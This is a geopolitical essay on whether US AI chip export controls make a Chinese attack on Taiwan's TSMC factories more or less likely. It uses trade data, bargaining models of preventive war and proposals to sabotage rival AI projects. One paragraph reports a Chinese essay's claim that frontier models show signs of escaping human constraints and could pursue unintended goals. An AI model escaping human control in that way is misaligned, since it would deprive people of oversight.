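Japan attacked in 1941 partly to seize oil that it could no longer buy. Ben Thompson's argument about Taiwan works differently: he fears that China has less reason to spare the island's chip factories once American rules stop it from using them. He made the argument in October 2022, three weeks after the first AI chip controls, and developed it in February 2025 in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. It has four steps:

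1. China needs TSMC's chips, which gives it a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone.
2. US controls deny China many of those chips and push it to manage without them.
3. The American AI industry still depends completely on TSMC.
4. An attack that destroyed TSMC would therefore cost China less than before, and would hurt the United States more than China.

The first step in the argument is a version of the silicon shield, the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects Taiwan from attack. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) explains that the original idea, from 2000, was that the United States would defend Taiwan for its chips as it had defended Kuwait for its oil. By 2021 China also depended on the chips, so Beijing had its own reason not to attack.

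Thompson argues that the controls remove one of several restraints on war. In his 2022 Stratechery essay he was still sceptical that a war would happen, because it would ruin both economies.

### Whether chips restrain Beijing

When US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded by banning imports of Taiwanese citrus fruit and some fish, and by halting exports of natural sand to the island. But it kept buying Taiwan's electronics. Chips were then China's biggest import, ahead of oil, according to the Lowy Institute's *Why deglobalisation brings war closer over Taiwan*.

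Beijing clearly protected its chip supply when it chose which imports to sanction. But its need for chips did not prevent a dangerous show of force in the same week, when its forces fired ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan and ships and aircraft had to avoid the exercise areas.

CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that politics would decide whether China attacks. China wanted Taiwan before the chip industry existed, and if Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack whatever the economic cost. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) disputes the "silicon shield", the idea that China's need for Taiwan's chips deters an attack. It argues that if losing the chips can deter Beijing, Beijing will probably wait until it can make its own, and that if Beijing is willing to risk war with the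 United States, a chip shortage will not stop it.

McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, replies that this confuses wanting Taiwan with deciding to invade it. Beijing has wanted the island for 75 years and has not invaded, because it expected an invasion to do China more harm than good. Losing access to advanced chips adds to that harm, even if chips have nothing to do with why Beijing wants Taiwan.

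McKinney's reply is sound, so what matters is how much chips add. Taiwan was selling China and Hong Kong chips and data-processing units at a rate of about $109 billion a year in mid-2025. McCallion cites an industry study in which each dollar of lost output at Taiwanese foundries costs the makers of electronic devices about 12 dollars in sales. At that ratio, the annual loss of sales would be:

$109 billion × 12 ≈ $1.3 trillion

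He also cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25–35%, or roughly $5–7 trillion at its present size. The two figures overlap, and lost sales overstate lost output, but a leader willing to accept the larger loss would be unlikely to be deterred by the smaller one. Losing chips would matter more to a leader who expected the United States to stay out, because it would account for a larger share of a smaller total loss.

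### What China still buys from Taiwan

China and Hong Kong's share of Taiwan's exports of chips and data-processing units fell from an average of 57% in 2017–2022 to 30.9% in 2025, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts. Most of the drop comes from the American AI boom, which raised Taiwan's sales to the United States much faster than its sales to China. The drop is therefore weaker support for Thompson's second step than it looks. The table combines these figures with those in Voronoi's *Taiwan's AI-Driven Tech Exports to the U.S. Surpass China in Q2 2025* (2025), Chinascope's *Taiwanese Exports to U.S. Exceed Exports to China for First Time* and ING's *Taiwan's trade surplus nearly doubled in 2025 amid AI-driven demand*.

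| Taiwan's exports | To China and Hong Kong | To the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data-processing units, second quarter of 2025 | $27.3 billion | $28.9 billion |
| Share of Taiwan's exports of these goods, 2025 | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| All goods, 2025 | $170.7 billion | $198.3 billion |
| Growth in all goods, 2025 | 13% | 78% |

Taiwan's total sales to China and Hong Kong thus grew in 2025, while their share of its exports fell. Sales in January 2026 were almost 50% higher than a year earlier, according to Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Surge to Record High in October*, but this exaggerates the increase because the Lunar New Year holiday left fewer working days in January 2025.

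Most of the chip trade continues because the controls cover a narrow class of product. Chinese phone makers can still buy processors that TSMC makes for Taiwan's MediaTek, and older planar chips are outside the foundry rule. If China bought a million more H200s a year in the absence of American or Chinese limits, they would cost $30 billion at $30,000 each, and much of that would go to Nvidia and South Korean memory makers. The controls have therefore removed far less trade than the $109 billion that remains, though the best chips are harder to replace than their price suggests.

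The trade figures also exaggerate China's own need for the chips. Hong Kong re-exports some of them, and mainland factories put many others into phones and computers for export. If the supply stopped, China would lose factory work and export income, but not all of the lost chips would have gone to its consumers and army.

Two trends support Thompson. Since November 2026, TSMC has needed licences from BIS to make advanced-node chips for Chinese designers. If BIS refuses most of them, the trade in phone and car processors will shrink too. China is also replacing Taiwan in older chips. Thompson estimates that China's share of world production of chips above 45 nm rose from 23% in 2019 to probably more than 35% in 2022. The American controls mostly don't cover those chips, so China's own investment explains much of that increase.

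On deterrence, McKinney argues much as Thompson does that the more chips China has learned to do without in peacetime, the smaller the shock would be if a war cut off the rest. Based on the 2025 figures, that shock would still be very large. Thompson's second step is largely right about AI chips but, so far, wrong about chips in general.

### TSMC in Arizona

The third step, American dependence, would weaken if TSMC could supply the United States from Arizona, where it plans to spend $265 billion. TSMC lists six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre there, and announced in July 2026 that it intended to build several more factories. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the eventual total at 12 chip and packaging plants. The dates in the next table come from GeekRadar's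 *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Factory | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | in volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | building finished in 2025, machines due from the fourth quarter of 2026, volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | machines due in September 2027, volume production planned by the end of the decade |
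| Fourth | not given | site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | not given | construction began on 4 December 2026, no production date |

The first factory is an alternative to Taiwan for some products. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*, and it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. Its 4 nm process is in the same family as the one TSMC uses for the H200.

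TSMC's newest processes still reach Arizona years after Taiwan. The company began making 3 nm chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before the date planned for Arizona. Its research is in Taiwan, and Thompson notes that the Taiwanese government does not let the company take its most advanced processes abroad.

Packaging is a more immediate weakness. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that two such plants should open by 2028. Until then, AI processors made in Phoenix generally have to go to Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to their memory. Wang's *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (2026) reports that South Korea also sends a growing share of its chip exports to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC is meanwhile building one of the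 world's largest packaging bases in southern Taiwan, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026).

The United States also depends on Taiwan for older chips. In 2019 it made only 9% of the world's chips above 45 nm and 6% of those between 28 and 45 nm. Thompson thinks older chips would be harder to replace than the best processors, because Intel makes advanced chips but gave up its old factories long ago, and no company has a commercial reason to build factories for older chips while TSMC's are running.

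Thompson is therefore right that the United States will depend on Taiwan for years, but it is less clear that this makes an attack more attractive to China. A government deciding whether to invade weighs its own gains and losses, so American losses matter only if Beijing wants to weaken the United States or if they change what Washington would do. A desire to weaken the United States would make an attack more likely, and Thompson worries that TSMC could become a target for that reason, as a way to deny the United States both advanced and basic chips.

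American dependence on Taiwan's chips probably helps deter an attack. The United States has a stronger reason to defend Taiwan if losing it would also mean losing the American AI industry, which is how the silicon shield was originally supposed to work. Pham and Scholten accept this logic when they warn that Washington will be less willing to defend the island if it brings enough chipmaking home. McCallion argues that the chips are not worth defending, because a war with China would do far more harm than any shortage. Beijing cannot be sure which view a US president would take, so American dependence makes Taiwan a more valuable target but also a more dangerous one to attack.

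### Why captured factories would probably not run

Some analysts claim instead that China might invade to take TSMC's factories. In June 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that the United States could go from two chip generations ahead of China to two behind if China absorbed Taiwan.

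The factories would first have to survive the fighting. McCallion quotes a US congressional commission's finding that uncontrolled shutdowns alone would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace. Many of the engineers would probably leave or refuse to work. TSMC would also lose its foreign suppliers of machines, parts, design software and chemicals. McCallion cites an industry study that found at least 50 points in the supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

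Pham and Scholten compare these suppliers to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They argue that if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a good reason to invade, because it could take over the world's best chipmaking at once. TSMC's reliance on foreign inputs removes most of that reward.

McKinney doubts that these obstacles would last forever. Chinese engineers have already made 7 nm chips on DUV machines, and he thinks they would in time find a "good enough" way to run what they captured. Even idle EUV machines might help the engineers in Shenzhen who are trying to build their own. Still, a factory that restarted years later with worse yields would be little to gain from a war, especially since China's own chipmakers will have advanced by then.

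This also limits another of McKinney's arguments, that controls could raise the risk of war whether or not China's chip programme succeeds. If it succeeds, China loses less by attacking, and if it fails, conquest may look like the only way to catch up. The argument about failure holds only if Beijing believes it could use Taiwan's factories, and the obstacles to that are severe.

### The proposal to disable the factories

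McKinney and Harris (2021) argued in *Broken Nest* that the United States could no longer rely on deterring China by threatening to defeat an invasion of Taiwan, because a Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to take the island in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. They proposed threatening economic and political punishment instead. Under one of these threats, Taiwan would destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded, to make certain that an invasion would end chip production there.

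The idea was very unpopular. Taiwan's defence minister rejected any American plan to blow up TSMC, although the proposal was for Taiwan to make the threat. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, said that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objected that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, so destroying the factories would weaken its defence in a war.

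In his 2024 reassessment, McKinney replies to Flournoy that an invasion would do most of that damage anyway. He also objects to the common argument that nobody needs to destroy the machines because China could not run them. He thinks relying on that almost invites Beijing to try, and that a certain loss would deter it better than a probable one.

By then a milder version existed. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could shut off its EUV machines remotely and that the Dutch government had practised for this. McKinney prefers this method because it could disable all the machines almost at once, reduces the risk of accidental destruction and involves a third party, which makes the threat more credible. But the shutdown signal has to reach the machines, and China could cut the fifteen fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet before invading. McKinney therefore wants Taiwan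 to have a satellite network that is hard to jam. Chinese engineers could also study machines that had only been switched off, or try to repair them.

McKinney still supports the idea but calls the gain in deterrence "without question on the margin", and thinks American export controls will reduce it as China learns to do without Taiwan's chips. The threat to disable the machines works if China wants to use the factories. But Thompson worries that China might attack to deny them to the United States, and the threat would be useless in that case because disabling the machines would achieve the same thing.

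### Thompson's remedy

Thompson would make China depend on Taiwan again. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei, which lost access to TSMC in 2020, have its designs made by TSMC again. He would also close the gaps in the limits on chipmaking equipment, so that SMIC could not offer a good alternative. To reduce American dependence over the longer term, he would pay for new US factories for older chips and for orders at Intel.

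The main drawback, he concedes, is that this would "unleash China in terms of AI", which the controls were meant to prevent. He thinks DeepSeek's success had already cast doubt on whether the controls could prevent it, and that a large American lead in AI might itself tempt Beijing to attack early. He also accepts the toolmakers' objection that a stricter equipment ban would help create Chinese competitors.

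The first half of the plan needs Beijing's cooperation, which looks doubtful after events since February 2025. Thompson expected Huawei to prefer TSMC's better chips even though its founder said it didn't need them. Companies may well prefer them, but the Chinese government held back H200s that Washington had licensed in 2026, and it is unlikely to let the country rely on TSMC to the same degree again. It might accept foreign chips for a few years while it built up its own industry, but reliance on TSMC would then discourage an attack only until China could make enough chips itself.

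The plan also sends Beijing conflicting signals. The offer of chips is meant to reassure it that supply will continue, but a stricter ban on machines signals that Washington wants to keep China dependent. Like the exchange Copeland proposed in 2022, the plan depends on a promise of supply that Beijing would now find hard to believe.

The United States has so far followed parts of Thompson's plan without adopting its central bargain. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200 but not of the company's best chips, and then made it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC. If Congress passes the MATCH Act's limits on equipment, China will face the restrictions Thompson proposed without the access that was supposed to make them safe. By his reasoning that is a poor combination, though it is the right one for a government that mainly wants to slow Chinese AI.

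### Blockade

China could also try to force Taiwan to give in by blockading its sea and air traffic. The factories would still be standing, but they could not run for long because Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel, including the natural gas that generates much of its electricity, and the factories need foreign chemicals and spare parts. McCallion cites an estimate that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers worldwide $490 billion in revenue. Replacing them permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. These figures date from 2021, before the AI boom.

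The chip controls matter more in a blockade than in an invasion. A blockade is a contest over which side gives in first, so relative losses, the core of Thompson's argument, directly affect the result. Beijing might stop and inspect ships, let through the fuel the factories need and the older chips that Chinese companies buy, and hold back AI processors bound for the United States. China would lose few AI processors itself, because it already gets few from Taiwan. Beijing could also relax the blockade at any time, which makes a blockade less risky than a landing.

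Taiwan could respond by refusing to ship chips and data-processing units to China, which would deny it about $9 billion of them a month on the 2025 figures. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States could stop supplying Chinese factories with the machines, parts and chemicals they still buy. Pham and Scholten think such threats could deter a blockade too, provided governments make clear in advance which Chinese actions would trigger them and which reversals governments would reward. The threats would work better if China still had a large trade to lose, so the new limits on what TSMC may make for Chinese designers weaken them. The packaging plants in Arizona would make the United States less vulnerable to a blockade, since it could finish at least some AI chips without sending them through it.

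## Whether a widening AI gap provokes or deters an attack

AI chips could also affect the risk of war by changing the balance of military power. If the United States pulls far ahead in AI, Beijing might attack Taiwan while it still has a good chance of winning, or it might decide that it would lose and not attack. Both predictions fit the same theory of war, and which is right depends on how fast the balance shifts and what Beijing believes about AI.

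### Why a declining state might fight

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon explains why bargaining may fail to avert one. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is always a peaceful deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and it cannot credibly promise not to, because no higher authority enforces agreements between states. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

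In this theory, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for such a war. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1, that a war would destroy a share d of it, and that the declining state's chance of winning will soon fall by Δ. If both states care about the long run, the declining state fights when:

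Δ × (1 − d) > d

In an invented example, the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and war would destroy 0.15 of the value in dispute, leaving 0.85. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the declining state. If it waits, its rival will have a 0.7 chance of winning and will insist on at least 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, leaving it at most 0.405. Fighting now is therefore slightly better. Powell's condition for war is also met, because the 0.2 fall in the state's chance of winning, multiplied by 0.85, is 0.17, which is more than the 0.15 that war would destroy.

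The state also has to be confident that its chance of winning will fall. If that chance stayed at 0.5, peace would be worth 0.575, so the state should fight only if it is at least 88% sure of the decline (0.15 ÷ 0.17). The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Fall in the chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | War now | Waiting, if the decline comes | Certainty needed to fight |
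|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 15% | 0.425 | 0.405 | 88% |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 15% | 0.425 | 0.490 | never fights |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 15% | 0.425 | 0.235 | 44% |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 30% | 0.350 | 0.510 | never fights |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 30% | 0.350 | 0.370 | never fights |

The prospect of a highly destructive war therefore deters even a state that expects a steep decline. But the deterrent effect depends on how the destruction compares with what is at stake, so it would be weaker for a leader who cares a great deal about Taiwan.

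Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone often causes war. Russia's growing power made German leaders much more willing to risk war in 1914, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### The argument from an American lead

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. American AI laboratories depend on chips from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to think the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, an attack could serve both to bring Taiwan under Beijing's control and to cut off the American chip supply.

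Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see several dates falling close together. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. Some AI executives expect AI that matches people across most tasks in the same period. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and that an attack after that would do less to slow American AI.

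In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* from January 2026, Ben Thompson argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board". Unlike nuclear weapons, he points out, AI depends on factories that Chinese missiles could easily destroy. This would not require an invasion, so the difficulty of running captured factories would be irrelevant. In a February 2025 Stratechery essay, he had argued that patience suits Beijing because China's relative position improves every year, and that American military AI could reverse this.

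For an attack to make sense on these grounds, Beijing would have to believe four things:

1. Advanced AI will decide who wins a war or a confrontation.
2. The American lead will last unless China attacks.
3. An attack on Taiwan's factories would end that lead.
4. Waiting would leave China worse off than a war.

### Whether Beijing thinks AI will be decisive

China's military expects AI to matter. It is working towards "intelligentised warfare", with AI in its weapons, command systems and logistics, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* reports that Pentagon analysts think China is still developing the concepts and capabilities for this. Xi has called AI an "epoch-defining technology". But a leader can hold these views without believing that the first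 country to build a superhuman system will dominate the rest.

The strongest recent warning came on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) writes that AI is reshaping the international balance of power and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. 青原 adds that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival.

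青原 blames repeated export controls by unnamed countries for eroding trust between the great powers and making it harder to cooperate on military AI. The essay recommends shared rules and a larger role for the United Nations, and does not mention a closing window to act, an American monopoly or the use of force. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that the essay does not call for slower AI development, and that some may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

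Public texts are weak evidence about war plans, since a government considering an attack is unlikely to publish its reasons. The essay's warning could also support another motive for attack. A leader who feared that an American laboratory might lose control of a dangerous system would want to stop it even if he trusted Washington's intentions.

Other Chinese writing suggests less urgency. Di's *China's AI Strategy* sets out a path of specialised applications with practical returns, and compares the American AI boom to the dot-com bubble. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes this path as a serious strategy. Chinese factories and robots could produce data that American companies cannot easily replicate, even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks. A government pursuing that strategy has less reason to treat a lag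 in language models as a military emergency.

Beijing's decision to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong is better evidence than these texts. A government that expected to fall behind militarily within a few years because it lacked compute would probably have used the chips. The decision is consistent with Beijing expecting a contest long enough for its own chip industry to contribute.

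### Whether the lead would last

Chinese leaders can find evidence that the AI gap is widening and evidence that it is narrowing. On most measures, Chinese models were only months behind American ones in 2026. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) says that the gap keeps narrowing and that the main limit on AI computing has moved from chips to electricity, which China has in abundance. But in January TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said his customers had told him that they had enough power and that chips were the bottleneck. Wei's account fits the evidence on Chinese hardware better, since Huawei's chips add only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

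A small lead could also grow quickly if AI systems start to improve themselves. Chinese developers take this possibility seriously. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". A country with many more chips could run more of the experiments that self-improvement needs, so its lead might widen within months, which is the kind of large, fast shift that Powell's condition requires.

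A very fast shift would also give Beijing little time to act. An invasion of Taiwan takes a long time to prepare, and the American system might already exist by the time Chinese leaders were sure of the danger. But the missile strike Thompson describes would need much less preparation.

### Whether an attack would end it

Destroying TSMC's factories would stop most of the supply of new American AI chips, but the United States would still have the chips already in its data centres and the models trained on them. Since 2022 the United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the United States could add nothing more and China doubled its stock every year, China would need almost three years to catch up.

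Even that assumes China could keep expanding during a war. It would lose the smuggled and rented Nvidia chips that provide almost half of its compute, and most of those chips depend on TSMC too. SMIC would probably lose foreign parts for its machines. Wei says a new factory takes two or three years to build, so the United States could start replacing its supply at about the time China caught up. If the United States still had a lead, it would also have a strong reason to use it against China, because the two countries would be at war.

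Beijing could slow American AI without going to war. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the supply chain for American AI infrastructure as highly exposed to spying and sabotage, partly because data centres rely on components made in China. Beijing could also copy American models or restrict rare earths again. A Chinese leader worried about American progress would probably try these options first.

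### Whether waiting would be worse

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that politics will remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. They also list reasons for Beijing to be cautious, including China's fragile economy, corruption scandals in its military and its troops' lack of combat experience. Beijing may also think Silicon Valley's AI forecasts are exaggerated.

Whether a widening AI gap provokes or deters an attack depends heavily on what China would have to accept in a later peace. If American AI only made an invasion of Taiwan hopeless, China could go on much as it does now. If Beijing thought that AI would let the United States find and destroy China's nuclear missiles before they could be fired, it would face a much worse future and might accept a much more damaging war to avoid it. 青原 does not describe this fear.

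An American lead therefore gives Beijing some motive to attack, but probably a weak one for now. In the original example, the state has to be 88% sure of its decline. If China's decline depends on both AI being decisive and the American lead lasting, and the two are independent, Beijing would have to be about 94% sure of each. This threshold would fall sharply if American AI seemed likely to bring a near-total military advantage. Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly after a spectacular demonstration of AI, so their present calm is a poor guide to how they would react.

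### The case that denying chips prevents war

Supporters of the controls think selling chips is the greater danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that selling them has "incredible national security implications". Some American lawmakers say Nvidia's best chips can speed up Chinese work on weapons design and intelligence analysis (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). A stronger Chinese military would have a better chance of taking Taiwan and so more reason to try.

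Powell's model captures this too. A state prefers war to the present situation if:

chance of winning × (1 − d) > value of the present situation

Suppose the present situation is worth 0.45 to China, on a scale where everything at stake is worth 1, and war would destroy 15% of what is at stake. If China had a 0.6 chance of winning, war would be worth 0.51 to it, and it would attack unless it got concessions. If its chance were 0.4, war would be worth 0.34, and it would not attack if it expected the balance of power to stay the same. If access to chips would raise China's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, withholding them would keep the peace.

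Amodei made a longer-term case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, it could match American AI and direct more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a time, and they might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. Supporters also expect the delay to give Washington a better negotiating position and time to strengthen Taiwan's defences.

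Amodei hopes for a lasting US advantage, but Thompson fears that same shift. China is deterred from attacking if its chance of winning is low, but it has a reason to attack early if it expects its position to decline steeply. The controls are safest if they keep an attack unattractive at every point without leading China to expect a sudden collapse in its position.

China's other military strengths reduce its incentive to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that China's rapid modernisation has moved the balance across the Taiwan Strait in its favour. Suppose that more ships and missiles raise China's chance of winning by 0.10 while the AI gap lowers it by 0.20. The net fall is 0.10, well below the 0.18 at which the state in the original example would start to consider war. If AI came to matter far more than ships and missiles, these gains would no longer keep the fall below that threshold.

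The claim about bargaining power has less support so far. Washington won Chinese concessions by suspending the affiliates rule in 2025, but Beijing refused most of the H200s that Washington later offered. Washington has also never told Beijing what it could do to get the limits on the best chips lifted.

### Restricted chips in Chinese military research

Chinese military institutions want Nvidia's chips and can get at least small numbers of them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) found that China was trying to evade the controls to obtain them because Huawei's and Cambricon's products still trail Nvidia's. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show that military-linked units repeatedly sought chips from the A100 to the H200, for uses including cybersecurity and nuclear simulation.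 The commission calls China's shortage of compute considerable and attributes it mainly to the export controls.

Baptista gives the most detailed recent case. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Its records for 2026 include these deals:

| Buyer within the university | Chips | Price in yuan | Stated purpose |
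|---|---|---|---|
| Management school | 2 H200s, bought | 874,700 | not given |
| Cybersecurity school | two servers with 8 H200s each, rented for seven months | 882,700 | adapting and training AI models |
| Another institute | at least 24 A100s, rented | 375,000 | structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |

The suppliers were little-known Chinese companies, and the records contain little information about where the chips came from. The management school paid about $61,500 for each H200, roughly twice the assumed $30,000 price of a licensed one. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes another blacklisted institution that still obtains Nvidia products.

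These records prove access to the chips, but not that the chips improved any weapon. A management school may have no military use for them, and the simulations could serve civilian or military engineering. The quantities are also tiny compared with the tens of thousands of chips used in a large training run.

A small number of chips can still be useful to a military laboratory. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's best published models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of ten H200s, so the cybersecurity school could run the model on its sixteen rented chips. The controls cannot realistically prevent this, but they can make it harder for the military to train its own frontier models or run thousands of copies at once, which is probably their greatest military effect.

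### Threats to disable AI projects

Another proposal would have the two countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. A state that saw a rival close to a decisive system could respond in stages:

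1. It would spy on the project to learn how far it had got.
2. It would sabotage the training covertly, through hackers or insiders.
3. It would openly attack data centres, or their power and cooling, with cyberweapons.
4. As a last resort, it would bomb them.

If both governments expect this, neither can count on winning a race to dominance, so both have less reason to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the stages clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and be more open about their projects. The threat could make Taiwan safer, because it would give Beijing a more limited way to stop an American project than a war over the island.

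The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. States can see a missile silo by satellite, but they cannot reliably tell how close a model is to becoming dangerous, so they might strike too early or too late. Sabotage may only delay a project, because a laboratory can copy its model's parameters to other sites. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, and carrying it out could start the war it was meant to prevent.

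The proposal may also reward whoever acts first. Nuclear deterrence works because the victim of an attack can still retaliate, whereas sabotage works best before the rival has finished its system. Suppose, in Powell's model, that striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, and being struck first lowers it to 0.4. That 0.2 difference is again enough to cause war when fighting destroys 15%, even though neither side was otherwise declining. The threat is more useful if both sides limit it to covert measures that a laboratory can recover from, but such measures would do less to stop a determined rival.

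### Whether agreements could remove the motive

An agreement could avert a preventive war without closing the AI gap. In the original example, it would be enough for China's chance of winning to fall to about 0.33 instead of 0.30. The hard part is making the promise believable, because a country with a decisive system would have little reason to keep an earlier promise to share power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that, in a race for superintelligence, such commitment problems are a more serious cause of war than states hiding their strength and resolve, the other main cause Fearon identifies.

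Fearon suggests that a rising state can make itself less threatening by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. The United States would do this by selling chips to China. It could not easily take back an H200 already in a Chinese data centre, whereas it could break a promise of future restraint. But the same chip could help China's military, so the reassurance weakens deterrence. Beijing's refusal of most H200s also suggests that it would not value the offer highly.

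Limits on both countries would avoid that trade-off, but the two have agreed on little so far. In November 2026 Trump said that he and Xi wanted "joint guardrails", without giving details. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, proposes starting with shared red lines on loss of control and criminal misuse, and a system for reporting incidents. He says in an interview with 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that if one side refuses limits, the others have little incentive to slow down. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, in *Ahead of Beijing*, also seek cooperation on loss of control.

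Such measures could prevent an accident that one side mistakes for an attack. They would also make Beijing less likely to act out of fear of a runaway American system, but they would not reduce its fear of one that the United States controls. Reducing that fear would require limits on the largest training runs or on military uses, with inspections. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use at a large data centre, which would give each side some warning if the other prepared to break the agreement. It would be harder for them to detect a better algorithm, which might shift the balance even if neither side added chips.
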